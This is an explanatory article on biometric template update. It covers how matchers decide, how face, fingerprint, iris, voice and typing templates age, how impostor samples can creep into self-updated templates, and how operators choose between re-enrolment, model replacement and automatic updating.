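# Updating biometric templates in service: when a matcher can safely learn from new samples

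## How a biometric matcher decides, and what an update changes

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, such as a face, fingerprint, iris, voice or typing rhythm. It unlocks phones, checks travellers at border gates and controls doors at workplaces. At enrolment, a person gives a first set of samples under supervision, and the system keeps a record of what it needs from them for later comparison. That record fits less well as the person ages or after the operator replaces the camera.

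An operator can call everyone back and enrol them again, which takes time and staff. Some systems instead extend or replace the record automatically with samples from everyday use. Researchers mostly call this template update. It is convenient, but unlike keeping a fixed record, it carries the risk that the system will wrongly accept someone and store that person's sample in somebody else's record.

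### From a sample to a decision

A sample is one capture of a trait, such as a face image or a fingerprint scan. Two captures of the same face never match pixel for pixel, so a matcher first reduces each one to features, which are numbers or labels that should vary little between captures of one person and a lot between people. In current face recognition, the features form an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. The network is trained to place embeddings of the same person close together. A template is the stored data that represents an enrolled person, and it may hold one or more embeddings.

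In the field's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), "biometric reference" is the preferred term for the whole stored record, and "template" refers to stored features, as opposed to stored images. In *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, however, Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012) remark that the literature uses "model", "biometric reference" and "template" more or less interchangeably.

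The decision itself is short. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes a face recognition system as two procedures built on one function F, which maps an image to an embedding. Enrolment takes an image b and stores t = F(b). Authentication takes a new image b′, computes F(b′), measures how far it lies from t, and returns accept or reject. For faces the measure is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. With s for the similarity and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

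accept if s(F(b′), t) ≥ τ

Some matchers compute a distance instead, so a smaller number means a closer match and the inequality is reversed. In either case, confirmation of a claim "does not determine truth, but rather indicates that a threshold has been met", in the words of ISO/IEC.

Systems use this comparison for either verification or identification. Verification checks a claimed identity. When a traveller presents a passport, for example, the gate compares her face with that one record. Identification searches a whole database to find out who somebody is, so the chance of a wrong match grows with the number of people enrolled. If a single comparison produces a wrong match once in 10,000 times and the comparisons are independent, a search against 1,000 templates will wrongly match nearly 10% of strangers. When the system also updates templates, a wrong match in verification can damage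 only the template of the person whose identity was claimed, but a wrong match in identification can put the stranger's sample into any template in the database.

The following example and its numbers are fictitious. Mara has enrolled her face on her phone, and the template holds ten embeddings of her. Her younger sister Ines looks rather like her, has never enrolled, and picks up the phone several times a day. Everyone in their household knows the passcode. At each attempt, the phone averages the similarity between the new embedding and each of the ten stored ones, and it unlocks if the average is 0.60 or higher. Other matchers may combine the ten scores differently, for instance by taking the highest.

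### Two kinds of error

The genuine user is the person the template belongs to. An impostor is anyone else whose sample the system compares with it, whatever their intentions. Ines therefore counts as an impostor even when she only wants to check the weather.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that the matcher accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it rejects. Suppose that a tester runs ten comparisons of each kind and obtains these similarities:

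- Genuine: 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.63, 0.52
- Impostor: 0.61, 0.57, 0.53, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.17, 0.09

| Threshold | Impostors accepted (FMR) | Genuine users rejected (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the highest impostor score (0.61) is above the lowest genuine score (0.52). At a threshold of 0.60, both error rates are 10%, which is the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a matcher's errors in one number, but it can mislead when the matcher updates its templates. Giot and colleagues recommend reporting FMR and FNMR separately, because methods that lower one over time tend to raise the other,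 and the EER does not show this.

Ten comparisons are far too few for a real test. IJB-C, a public face benchmark, specifies 19,557 genuine comparisons and 15,638,932 impostor comparisons. At an FMR of one in a million, even that many impostor comparisons yield only about sixteen false matches. The comparisons are also not independent, because the same 3,531 people recur in them. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) estimates that at this FMR the benchmark has the statistical weight of fewer than half of its 6.2 million possible pairs of people. The same paper reports that accuracy at low FMR is inflated by an order of magnitude when people from the matcher's training data also appear in the test. It is therefore reasonable to ask how a vendor measured a very low advertised FMR.

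The second reason for caution, which matters more to Mara, is that an FMR comes from a test protocol that usually compares people who happen to be in a dataset. ISO/IEC notes that such trials do not accurately model how a system behaves in the presence of impostors, and that identical twins need separate consideration. It also reserves the term "false accept rate" for whole transactions rather than single comparisons. Somebody who may try several times, and who shares half her genes with the owner, can have a much better chance of being accepted than the FMR suggests.

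### What changes after enrolment

Concept drift occurs when the data that a deployed model receives change over time, so that what it learned fits less well. In *Biometrics in a data stream context*, Pisani and de Carvalho apply this idea to biometrics, where samples arrive as a stream, their features may change, and the stored references go out of date. For a matcher, concept drift is any change in the incoming samples, or in the people who give them, that makes the template or the threshold fit less well than at enrolment.

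Mara herself may change as she grows older, has an injury or learns to hold the phone differently, and how fast she changes depends on the trait. Template ageing is the rise in recognition error as the time between enrolment and use grows. ISO/IEC now prefers the term "reference ageing", and its definition covers only errors caused by changes in the trait over time. By that definition, a rise in a matcher's errors after three years is not necessarily ageing.

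A change in the sensor or the surroundings may alter the samples even when Mara's face stays the same. For example, a repair shop might fit a different front camera, or she might start a job with night shifts and unlock the phone in the dark.

The other people who use the system can also change while the genuine user and the camera stay the same. Ines may look more like her sister as she gets older, or a cousin may move in. Giot and colleagues saw something similar in typing rhythm when they tested updates on 51 users who had each given 400 samples over eight sessions. Without any update, the FNMR fell over the sessions as users got used to typing the password. The FMR rose, which the researchers attribute to impostors also getting better at typing it. In such a case, Mara's template may still describe her well but keep other people out less reliably than before.

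Finally, the manufacturer may ship a new matching model. The effect on stored templates can be worse than years of ageing, even though the incoming data have not drifted. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) reports that when one network produces the template and another produces the new embedding, two images of the same person score like images of strangers. This holds even for networks with the same architecture, training data and settings. Each network arranges faces in its own way, so distances between embeddings from different networks carry no useful information.

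These causes affect scores differently, so it helps to distinguish them. A change in one person lowers that person's genuine scores, usually slowly. A new camera suddenly lowers the scores of everyone who uses it. A change in the user population can raise impostor scores without affecting genuine scores, so complaints from genuine users won't reveal it.

### What an operator can change in service

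An operator who wants to respond can change the template, the threshold or the model.

A change to the template affects one person. It is the natural response when that person has changed, and it can also adjust for a new camera or new lighting, one user at a time. A change to the threshold normally affects everyone, unless the system keeps a separate one for each user. It leaves the stored data unchanged and only shifts the balance between the two errors, as in the table above. *Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Rattani, Roli and Granger, 2015) also describes adapting the score, in which the system corrects each score for the quality of the sample before applying the threshold. For a blurred sample, this has much the same effect as using a separate threshold.

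Changing the model affects every template at once. Given the result on mixed networks, the operator has to recompute all templates with the new model. This is routine if the original images are still on file, but if the system kept only embeddings, the operator needs a new sample from each person.

Of these, the template is the part that some systems change without anyone approving each change. ISO/IEC calls this "biometric reference adaptation" and defines it as "automatic incremental updating of a biometric reference". It defines re-enrolment separately, as establishing a new reference for someone already enrolled, which requires newly captured samples. The 2022 edition is current, although ISO/IEC marked it for revision in January 2025.

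The definition of reference adaptation does not require any particular evidence of who gave the new sample, which is the most important point for safety. In a self-update, the system adds a sample to the template because the matcher scored it as genuine. *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* (2020) describes the traditional method for faces, in which the system derives an update threshold from the samples it already holds, measures the distance from each new sample to the user's templates, and adds the samples that fall within the threshold. This threshold may be stricter than the one for access. Practice otherwise varies, and *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023) finds hardly any strong and widely accepted rules in the literature.

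In a confirmed update, the system adds a sample only after the user passes a check separate from the match score, such as entering a passcode. The research literature describes a related but stronger method, supervised update, in which a person labels the samples. *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (2012) states that only supervised update guarantees that no impostor data enter the template. A passcode offers less protection because it proves only that somebody knew it, and in Mara's household that could be Ines.

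### When the matcher labels its own data

ISO/IEC distinguishes a verified claim, for which the comparison met the threshold, from a true claim, which somebody knows to be true from information outside the biometric system. Self-update treats every claim that scores high enough as true. The matcher therefore labels its own new data, and those labels depend on the same template that the data will then change.

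Suppose the household phone stores every sample it accepts and drops the oldest of the ten each time. An embedding of Ines has a similarity of 0.55 to those of Mara and 0.85 to other embeddings of Ines. On an ordinary day she scores 0.55 and the phone stays locked. One evening poor light raises her score by 0.05 to 0.60, the phone opens, and her embedding replaces one of Mara's. Her ordinary score is now (9 × 0.55 + 0.85) / 10 = 0.58, so a rise of 0.02 is enough next time. After a second stored sample, her ordinary score is 0.61, which is high enough to open the phone without help from the light. Each time she unlocks it, she adds another embedding of herself.

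Mara is unlikely to notice. If her own embeddings have a similarity of 0.80 to one another, her score has dropped from 0.80 to 0.75, still well above the threshold. Her own unlocks counteract this change because her new samples replace older ones, including Ines's. The outcome depends a good deal on which sister uses the phone more.

An impostor update stores an impostor's sample in a genuine user's template. Rattani and colleagues use "creep-in of identity" for the point at which the genuine person has lost the template to somebody else, and they cite studies in which impostor samples got in even under stringent thresholds. Orrù (2021), in *Template update algorithms and their application to face recognition systems*, describes impostors in the template as a severe breach of security. An update threshold of 0.70 makes the first error much rarer, but that error still makes the next one easier.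 Ines would need a lift of 0.15 for her first stored sample and 0.12 for her second.

A strict update threshold can also harm the template. In the test with ten genuine samples, a threshold of 0.80 would store the best four and no impostor, but it would skip the other six, which differ most from the template and could show how the person has changed. A missed update is the failure to store a genuine sample that would have kept the template current. Giot and colleagues point out that a template with too many missed updates also drifts away from its owner, because it stays the same while the owner changes.

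Their typing experiment gives some measure of this conflict. They made 30% of the incoming samples impostor samples, ran the sequence 100 times and averaged the results. For most of the update methods they compared, the larger the share of impostor samples stored, the smaller the share of genuine samples missed. The FMR was closely related to the share of impostor samples stored. This is consistent with one error leading to others, but the experiment does not isolate that effect. The system uses the same score to decide whom to admit and which samples to store, so the FMR and the share of impostor samples stored would move together to some extent anyway. The FMR also rose over the sessions even when the researchers had switched updating off.

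## Why stored templates stop matching: growth, ageing, injury, wear and habit

Bodies and habits change at different speeds. A small child's face can outgrow its template within a year or two, an adult's face usually stays recognisable for much longer, and a deep cut can spoil a fingerprint in a second. Updates could follow a slowly ageing face because everyday samples capture the intermediate stages, but surgery leaves no such stages. Some changes also reverse, so if an operator replaces a template during an illness, the new one may no longer match a month later.

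### How to tell ageing from everything else

Fitting a single line to genuine scores against time since enrolment, the obvious way to measure ageing, can show ageing where none exists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a school enrols two children. Leo is five, fidgets in front of the camera, and scores 0.70 at every later visit for eight years. Nora is eleven, holds still, and scores 0.90 at every visit, but she leaves after two years. The average score falls from 0.80 to 0.70 when Nora leaves, so the fitted line slopes downwards although neither template has aged.

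The error can also go the other way. If people whose templates fail stop using the system, the remaining scores look stable.

Longitudinal studies avoid much of this by following the same people for years and giving each of them a separate baseline. For a sample that person i gives T months after enrolment, the model is:

score = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) × T + error

Here a is the average score at the start, and aᵢ is how far above or below it person i starts. b is the average change per month, and bᵢ is how far person i's change differs from that average. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects or multilevel model. Fitted to Leo's and Nora's scores, it would give baselines of 0.70 and 0.90 and a change of zero. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) prefers this model because fitting a single line to all the scores doesn't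 account for which person each score came from.

Researchers then add other variables that could affect the score, such as age at enrolment and image quality. Young children are harder to photograph well, and a scratched sensor lowers scores even when the person has not changed. With these variables in the model, b estimates the monthly change in score among comparisons with similar age at enrolment and image quality, but it is not corrected for anything the researchers did not measure.

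Collecting more data does not remove one confounder. A person's age at verification equals their age at enrolment plus the elapsed time, so any two of these determine the third. Suppose Leo enrolled at five and his template fits less well at nine. A regression cannot separate the effect of the four years elapsed from the effect of being nine, because every child enrolled at five is nine after four years. Researchers have to choose two of the three variables and interpret the result accordingly.

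A simpler method is to sort the comparisons into a table, with a row for each age at enrolment and a column for each time gap. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) does this for children's faces over gaps of up to eight years, and lists how many children remain in each cell. Each row keeps the age at enrolment fixed, but the children in later columns are older when the later image is taken, and may not be the same children.

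Match scores can also fall without raising the error rate. If Mara's average score started at 0.80 and dropped by 0.01 a year, it would take twenty years to reach her phone's threshold of 0.60, although her worst samples, taken in poor light, would start to fail long before that. Two studies of the same people can therefore reach different conclusions if one reports average scores and the other reports rejections.

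### Faces

A child's face changes shape gradually and permanently as the skull, jaw and nose grow, and the change continues through the teenage years. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) tested a commercial matcher, an early neural network and a combination of the two on children aged 2 to 18. After one year, the combination ranked the right child first in only 77.86% of searches, at an FMR of 1%. Commercial matchers of that time were trained mostly on adult faces, so the figure is dated, but it shows that a child can outgrow a template within a year when the matcher handles growth poorly.

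NIST's newest results concern border photographs taken 10 to 15 years apart. Grother describes 3.8 million searches of a database of 1.6 million people, balanced by sex, age group and time gap. The miss rate is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to find that person. With an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024, the miss rate after ten years for people enrolled as young teenagers was 15.5% for girls and 22.3% for boys. Accuracy was best for people between 30 and 60. Men were easier to recognise than women except in the teenage years. Grother notes that some other algorithms did much better.

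With a Panasonic algorithm from 2023, miss rates rose only slowly between the tenth and fifteenth years and were again highest for teenagers. This suggests that most of the change that makes a teenager's template stop matching happens in the first ten years, but the data start at ten years, so they can't show when in that decade it happens. The rates also don't apply directly to a phone or a passport gate, because searching 1.6 million people usually requires a stricter threshold than a single comparison.

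As adults age, their skin slowly loses elasticity and wrinkles, and fat and muscle shift. These changes are mostly permanent, but weight can go up and down, and a beard can appear or disappear within weeks. The best-known study of adult ageing is by Best-Rowden and Jain (2018), who fitted models of the kind described above to repeated police photographs of 18,007 people. Genuine scores fell over time, but a matcher could still recognise 99% of people about six years after the first photograph, at an FMR of 0.01%. The study used commercial matchers that are now obsolete.

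Better face matchers have delayed the point at which adults' stored templates stop matching, but they have not removed the problem. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. One person's photographs are weak evidence, but the improvement agrees with NIST's large tests. NIST (2020) reported that the best algorithms missed close to 0.1% of people in searches of 12 million good portraits, and attributed the remaining errors largely to long-run ageing, facial injury and poor images. Six years later, Grother still lists long-term ageing, children and injury among the remaining causes of error.

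Some systems store faces in a more compact form. Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, measured ageing in templates of 64 and 128 bits, which are small enough for a smart card. They reduced each embedding to 64 or 128 numbers and kept only the sign of each, as a one or a zero. Two such templates differ by their Hamming distance, the count of positions where the bits disagree. For each of 566 people with photographs at three or more ages, the researchers fitted a line:

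distance = a + b × age gap

Each person has a separate a and b, so differences between people's baselines cannot create a false trend. The median slope was 1.36 bits per decade for 64-bit templates (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.66) and 2.57 bits for 128-bit templates (2.05 to 3.14). At that rate, the median person's 64-bit template would be about four bits further from a new sample after thirty years. The photographs come from AgeDB, a public collection of uncontrolled pictures, so the slope may also include differences in camera and lighting that increase with the age gap.

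Ganmati and colleagues conclude that shorter templates are more stable, but their figures hardly support this. Both lengths lose about 2% of their bits per decade, and a threshold for 128 bits would normally allow about twice as many differing bits as one for the shorter template. Their tests by age group don't support the conclusion either. They report that the matcher accepted fewer than 1% of genuine comparisons at an FMR of 1%, which is worse than guessing and hard to reconcile with the equal error rates of 2% to 5% in the same table. The rates of bit loss are the usable result, and they suggest slow ageing.

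Jaw surgery, a nose operation or a serious burn can, within a day, alter the facial features that a matcher relies on. The face then keeps changing for weeks or months as the swelling goes down, so a sample from the first week may be nearly as poor a template as the old one. Minor procedures may make no difference to a modern matcher.

### Fingerprints

The pattern of ridges on a fingertip forms before birth and normally lasts for life, but its size and clarity change. As a child's finger grows, the points where ridges end or split move farther apart. Many matchers compare the positions of these points. In old age, the skin becomes thinner, drier and less elastic, so the ridges leave a fainter print.

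Over seven years, similarity scores for two prints of the same finger fall by around 15% in adults and in teenagers aged 13 to 17, by around 30% in the elderly, and by around 50% in children under 13. The effect on rejections depends on how far the scores were above the matcher's threshold.

Yoon and Jain (2015) studied ageing in adult fingerprints using records of 15,597 people whom the Michigan State Police had booked repeatedly, with at least five sets of prints per person over at least five years. Genuine scores fell significantly as the interval between prints grew, while impostor scores hardly changed. Accuracy at the settings that real systems use nevertheless stayed stable for up to twelve years, the longest interval in the data.

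A 2005 analysis of German federal police records found that the FNMR doubled over ten years. This need not conflict with the Michigan result, because a very small rate can double without anyone at the counter noticing. In *Fingerprints, Forever Young?*, Kessler, Henniger and Busch also used a multilevel model and found no effect of time on genuine scores over up to twelve years, but their sample of 20 people was too small to rule out a decline of the size that Yoon and Jain found in thousands. Yoon and Jain's study is the better guide for adults, though its matchers are more than ten years old.

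Everyday damage to the fingertips often matters more than age. The ridge pattern is anchored in the deeper layer of the skin, so a shallow cut or a blister usually heals to the same pattern within weeks. A cut that reaches the deeper layer leaves a permanent scar across the ridges. Bricklayers, cleaners and others who handle rough materials or harsh chemicals can wear their ridges flat. The ridges grow back when the hands rest, but people who do this work every day may never rest their hands long enough.

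Flare-ups of skin diseases such as eczema and psoriasis can crack or thicken the skin within days, and the fingerprint may recover when the flare-up ends. Some cancer drugs, notably capecitabine, can inflame and peel the skin of the palms and fingertips, usually over weeks of treatment, until the ridges are hardly visible. The prints often return after the patient stops taking the drug. If a system replaces the old template while the finger is worn or inflamed, it may discard the record that would have matched best after recovery.

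### Irises

The iris is the coloured ring around the pupil, and its fine texture forms largely before birth. It lies behind the cornea, which protects it from the wear that affects fingers. But the pupil constantly widens and narrows, which compresses or stretches the texture around it, and matchers correct for this imperfectly. Pupils also tend to become smaller with age, so even an unchanged iris can look different in an image taken twenty years later.

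Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers (2025), in *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition*, tested how well children's irises keep matching over time. They followed 276 children at schools in Potsdam, New York, who had enrolled between the ages of 4 and 12. In fourteen sessions between 2016 and 2024, they collected 18,318 images, all with the same model of camera. They used each child's first session as the template, never updated it, and compared it with every later session. This gave 45,927 genuine comparisons at intervals of 6 to 102 months.

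Two matchers scored every comparison. VeriEye, a commercial product, gives a similarity score. OpenIris, which is open source, turns the iris texture into bits and reports the Hamming distance, the share of those bits that differ, so a larger number means a worse match. The statistical model gave each child a separate baseline and rate of change, and it included age at enrolment, image quality and the difference in pupil size.

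VeriEye's score fell by 0.60 points a month for left eyes and 0.68 for right eyes. Over eight years, that is a drop of 58 to 65 points, or about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. OpenIris's distance rose by 0.023 to 0.028 over the same period, also about half a standard deviation. Ageing therefore seems to have affected the two matchers' results about equally.

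Venkataswamy and colleagues regard the change in OpenIris as genuine ageing, but attribute the decline in VeriEye to the children's age at enrolment and their development. Children who enrolled at 10 to 12 scored at least half a standard deviation better than those who enrolled at 4 or 5. VeriEye's scores also declined faster in children who enrolled younger. In right eyes, a child who enrolled at ten lost 0.67 points a month less than one who enrolled at four. When the researchers put age at enrolment, age at verification and elapsed time into one model, the effect of time on VeriEye's scores for right eyes shrank to 0.16 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero.

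The last step is weak because no regression can separate those three quantities, and the researchers say that the model violates this condition and serves only as a diagnostic. Age at verification rises by a year for every year that passes, so it can absorb the effect of time without explaining it. Another of their models replaces elapsed months with years of growth and finds a loss of 7.29 points a year for left eyes and 8.17 for right eyes, but these are just the monthly losses multiplied by twelve. A lower baseline among the youngest children cannot explain the decline either, because the model already gives every child a separate baseline.

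The steeper decline among the youngest children is better evidence, since it suggests that growth or behaviour in early childhood plays a part. A direct comparison of the matchers did find different trends over time, but VeriEye's scores fall as a match gets worse, while OpenIris's rise. Unless the researchers reversed one scale, the test would have found a difference even if matches worsened equally on both. Whether growth is the cause matters little to an operator in practice, because the template matches less well either way.

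The error rates still stayed low. Between the early and late intervals, VeriEye's FNMR rose from 0.10% to 0.20%, and OpenIris's rose from 0.07% to 0.33% over the 102 months. The researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same children's data to give an FMR of about 0.1%. For OpenIris, they raised the allowed distance from the factory setting of 0.35 to 0.42, which cut the overall FNMR from 2.65% to 0.29%. A school that kept the factory setting could expect about nine times as many false rejections, and even with the new setting, another group of children might have somewhat higher error rates.

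Most failures came from poor image capture. All 164 image pairs that at least one matcher rejected came from 26 of the children, typically with blur, hair across the eye or half-closed lids. Many of these children matched again at a later session. The researchers also call pupil size a dominant influence, with an effect of 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations for VeriEye. That figure compares image pairs with identical pupil sizes to pairs with the largest possible difference in the ratio of pupil to iris radius, from 0 (a closed pupil) to 1 (a pupil that fills the iris), a range no healthy eye shows. A more ordinary difference of 0.1 lowers VeriEye's score by about 36 to 44 points, which is less than the drop over eight years of elapsed time.

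The results nonetheless favour the iris for children, and Venkataswamy and colleagues use them to argue for longer intervals between re-enrolments. All the children came from one small town, most were white, and none were followed for more than eight and a half years.

Laser correction of short sight reshapes the cornea and doesn't alter the iris, but cataract surgery is done through the pupil and can leave it misshapen or damage the iris tissue, usually permanently. Severe inflammation or a blow to the eye can have similar effects. Most people who have cataract surgery may still match, but the change is sudden and age doesn't predict it well.

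### The dispute over adult irises

For years, many researchers assumed that an iris template would last a lifetime. Baker, Flynn and colleagues challenged this in *Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse*, which compared pairs of images taken about four years apart with pairs taken closer together. Genuine comparisons failed more often across the longer gap, and the group took this as evidence of template ageing.

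NIST reached a different conclusion in its 2013 study IREX VI, which applied a mixed-effects model to the records of 7,876 frequent border crossers. The average Hamming distance rose slightly with time, but NIST judged that the rise had no significant effect on recognition failures.

NIST bases its case partly on having studied far more people than the Notre Dame group, whose samples were small enough that a handful of poor sessions could raise the failure rate. It also relies on a model that fits a separate line to each eye, so that differences between people aren't mistaken for change over time. In NIST's view, differences in pupil size and capture conditions could account for much of what the Notre Dame group measured, with no change in the iris texture. Grother still defines permanence by how fast the average distance in the population increases.

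The Notre Dame researchers replied that an average is the wrong measure, because rejections come from the worst comparisons, and these can multiply while the average barely moves. They also objected that the border system behind NIST's data had logged only successful matches, so a regression on those scores will tend to underestimate ageing. Unlike NIST, they count it as ageing if pupils shrink as people grow older and this makes an old template fail.

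Both objections to the NIST study are sound, though neither shows how large the missing effect was. If very few crossings failed, the missing scores would change the slope only a little. NIST's doubts about small samples are just as reasonable. The children's study, which kept its failures and had a fairly large sample, partly supports each side. With OpenIris, the FNMR rose nearly fivefold, the kind of relative increase the Notre Dame group emphasises. But it still ended at a third of one percent, and image quality explained most of the failures. Because the study tested children, it does not settle the original question for adults.

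An operator can act without establishing why old templates fail. If they fail because pupils have become smaller, the person at the gate is still turned away, but better lighting might help as much as a new template.

### Voices and habits

A voice depends on the size and shape of the throat and mouth and on the vocal folds, the two bands of tissue that vibrate when a person speaks. All of these grow in childhood. Venkataswamy and colleagues say children's voices vary more than their irises because the vocal tract is developing. A boy's voice can drop permanently within months during puberty. Adult voices change slowly over decades. A cold can make anyone hoarse overnight and clear up within a week, while surgery on the vocal folds may change the voice permanently. Health, mood and the microphone all affect a recording, so one poor score is weak evidence of ageing.

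Behaviour changes with practice as well as with changes in the body, as in the typing experiment by Giot and colleagues. The effect of practice is fast at first and slows as the movement becomes routine. A new keyboard or a plaster cast can alter typing rhythm on the same day. When the cast comes off, the old rhythm may return, though perhaps not completely.

Movements that people have practised for years seem more durable. *Individuality That is Unheard of* identified pianists by irregularities in the timing of their scales that were too small for listeners to hear. The method still recognised them 27 months later, with a success rate that did not differ significantly from the original. The group was small and the margin of error wide, so some decline could have gone unnoticed. Trained pianists have repeated their scales for most of their lives, whereas someone who chose a new password last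 week is still getting used to typing it, so an early typing template may capture unpractised movements.

The table compares the main changes. The speeds are approximate, and those for injuries, illnesses, drugs and voices are based on general medical experience rather than tests of matchers.

| Trait and cause | Speed | Gradual or abrupt | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face: growth | Months to years | Gradual | No |
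| Face: adult ageing | Many years | Gradual | No |
| Face: injury or surgery | Hours, then weeks or months of healing | Abrupt | Swelling yes, new shape mostly no |
| Fingerprint: growth | Years | Gradual | No |
| Fingerprint: thinner, drier skin in old age | Years | Gradual | Mostly no |
| Fingerprint: shallow cut | At once | Abrupt | Yes, within weeks |
| Fingerprint: deep scar | At once | Abrupt | No |
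| Fingerprint: manual work | Days to weeks | Gradual | Yes, if the hands can rest |
| Fingerprint: eczema or psoriasis | Days to weeks | Either | Often, but it may return |
| Fingerprint: some cancer drugs | Weeks | Gradual | Often, after treatment |
| Iris: texture | Very slow, and disputed | Gradual | No |
| Iris: pupil size | Seconds, plus a slow decrease over decades | Both | Yes from moment to moment, not with age |
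| Iris: surgery or injury | At once | Abrupt | Mostly no |
| Voice: growth and puberty | Months to years | Gradual | No |
| Voice: adult ageing | Decades | Gradual | Mostly no |
| Voice: a cold | Hours to days | Abrupt | Yes |
| Typing: practice | Days to weeks | Gradual | Partly, after a long break |
| Typing: new keyboard or injured hand | At once | Abrupt | Often, when the cause has gone |

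## Deciding whether to re-enrol, replace the matching model or update automatically

Operators usually hear about ageing templates through complaints. A user who can't get in may have aged, but the camera may also be dirty, or a recent software release may have shifted everyone's scores. A new template won't fix a dirty camera, and automatic updating can make matters worse by storing poor samples that match poorly once someone cleans the lens.

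### Finding the cause in a live system

A live system records scores and decisions, but usually not who gave each sample. When Mara's phone rejects an attempt, the log does not show whether it wrongly rejected Mara or correctly rejected Ines. Operators can look only at accepted attempts, most of which are genuine, but this leaves out the genuine attempts that were rejected and so understates the decline in genuine scores.

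In the first example, the ten genuine scores average 0.75, and the nine accepted at a threshold of 0.60 average 0.78. If ageing lowers every score by 0.10, the true average drops to 0.65 and the matcher rejects three attempts in ten instead of one. The seven accepted scores average 0.71, so the average in the log of accepted attempts falls by only about 0.06. The Notre Dame researchers objected to NIST's border data for this reason.

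The operator can learn more from what happens right after a rejection. If the phone rejects a face and somebody enters the correct passcode within half a minute, the rejected attempt was probably Mara's. Suppose a month's log holds 900 accepted attempts and 150 rejected ones, and a passcode followed 100 of the rejections. Counting those 100 as genuine gives an FNMR of 100 in 1,000, or 10%. If Mara also made the other 50 attempts and gave up, the rate is 14%. If Ines made 30 of the 100 attempts and then typed the passcode herself, it is 7%. The trend is more useful than the level, but only while habits in the household stay the same. If Mara gets tired of being rejected and starts typing the passcode without trying her face, the estimated FNMR will fall even though her template is no better.

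A rejection followed within seconds by a successful second attempt suggests poor capture more than ageing. At a staffed entrance, a guard who checks an identity card after each rejection provides a much better label than a passcode. An operator without guards can invite a random sample of users each year for supervised test captures. This takes staff time but yields genuine scores with the failures included.

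The operator can sort rejections by user, sensor and date to tell a worn sensor from a change in a user's biometric trait. The table is a rule of thumb for a building with several readers.

| Where scores fall | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One user, at every reader | The person has changed, or the template was poor from the start | Take new supervised samples |
| One user, at one reader | Height, angle or habit at that reader | Adjust the reader or show the user how to use it |
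| Many users, at one reader | Worn or dirty sensor, or new lighting | Clean, repair or relight |
| Many users, at every reader, from one day to the next | New software or settings | Check the release and reverse it if necessary |
| Many users, at every reader, over weeks | Season, such as dry fingertips in winter | Wait, or adjust the capture |
| Mostly people who enrolled long ago, at every reader | Template ageing | Plan re-enrolment or another remedy for that group |

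Someone who always uses the same door could belong in either of the first two rows, and using another door for a day will usually show which one. A phone has one camera and often only one user, so its owner cannot make this comparison. The manufacturer could compare phones of the same model if owners agree to share their scores.

A single user produces little data. An employee who makes 50 attempts a month at an FNMR of 2% has about an 8% chance of three or more rejections by chance alone, if the rejections are independent. Among 200 such employees, about 16 will have such a month. An operator who re-enrolled everyone with three or more rejections would call them in although nothing is wrong with their templates.

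A quick test before re-enrolment avoids some wasted work. The operator takes two fresh supervised samples on separate occasions and compares them with each other and with the old template. If they match each other well but match the template badly, the template is out of date. If they also match each other badly, a new template won't help much. With a modern matcher, fresh samples of an adult's face rarely match each other badly, but those of a very young child's face do. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) compared children's first-session images with images from six later sessions over two years. The best result was in the second session, when the network MagFace accepted 47.55% of genuine comparisons at an FMR of 0.1%. The researchers found that short-term ageing added little difficulty after that. Frequent re-enrolment would probably not help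 these children much until matchers work better on infant faces.

### What the remedies cost and whom they reach

| Remedy | Cost | Security | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the template alone | Nothing at first, then more rejections and manual checks | No new way in for impostors | Adults with stable traits, and people whose change will reverse |
| Enrol more varied samples at the start | A few extra minutes per person | Supervised, but each extra sample can also match an impostor | New users, for changes in pose, light or glasses |
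| Re-enrol | Staff, travel and waiting time | As good as the identity check at the desk | Everyone who turns up, including after surgery |
| Replace the matching model | Engineering, testing and possibly new samples | Needs new thresholds; stored images are a privacy risk | Everyone at once |
| Update automatically | Little per user, plus monitoring | Impostors' samples can enter the template | Frequent users whom the matcher still accepts |

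Doing nothing is reasonable more often than the literature on updating might suggest. Yoon and Jain found that fingerprint accuracy in adults stayed stable for up to twelve years, and a bricklayer's worn ridges may grow back over a holiday. But an operator under pressure from complaints may lower the matching threshold instead, which helps a few people but makes it easier for impostors to match any template.

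Varied enrolment prepares the matcher for changes that staff can capture at enrolment, such as wearing glasses, but not for ten years of ageing. If the matcher takes the highest score over ten stored samples, an impostor gets ten chances to match, so the FMR can be up to ten times that of a single sample. The real increase is smaller because the ten samples resemble one another, but the operator still has to set the threshold for the whole template.

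Automatic updating can follow a slow change that nobody planned for, but it works only while the matcher still recognises the person. Someone whose face has just been changed by surgery can't provide a sample that passes the update threshold, and someone who uses the system once a year provides too few samples for it to track gradual changes.

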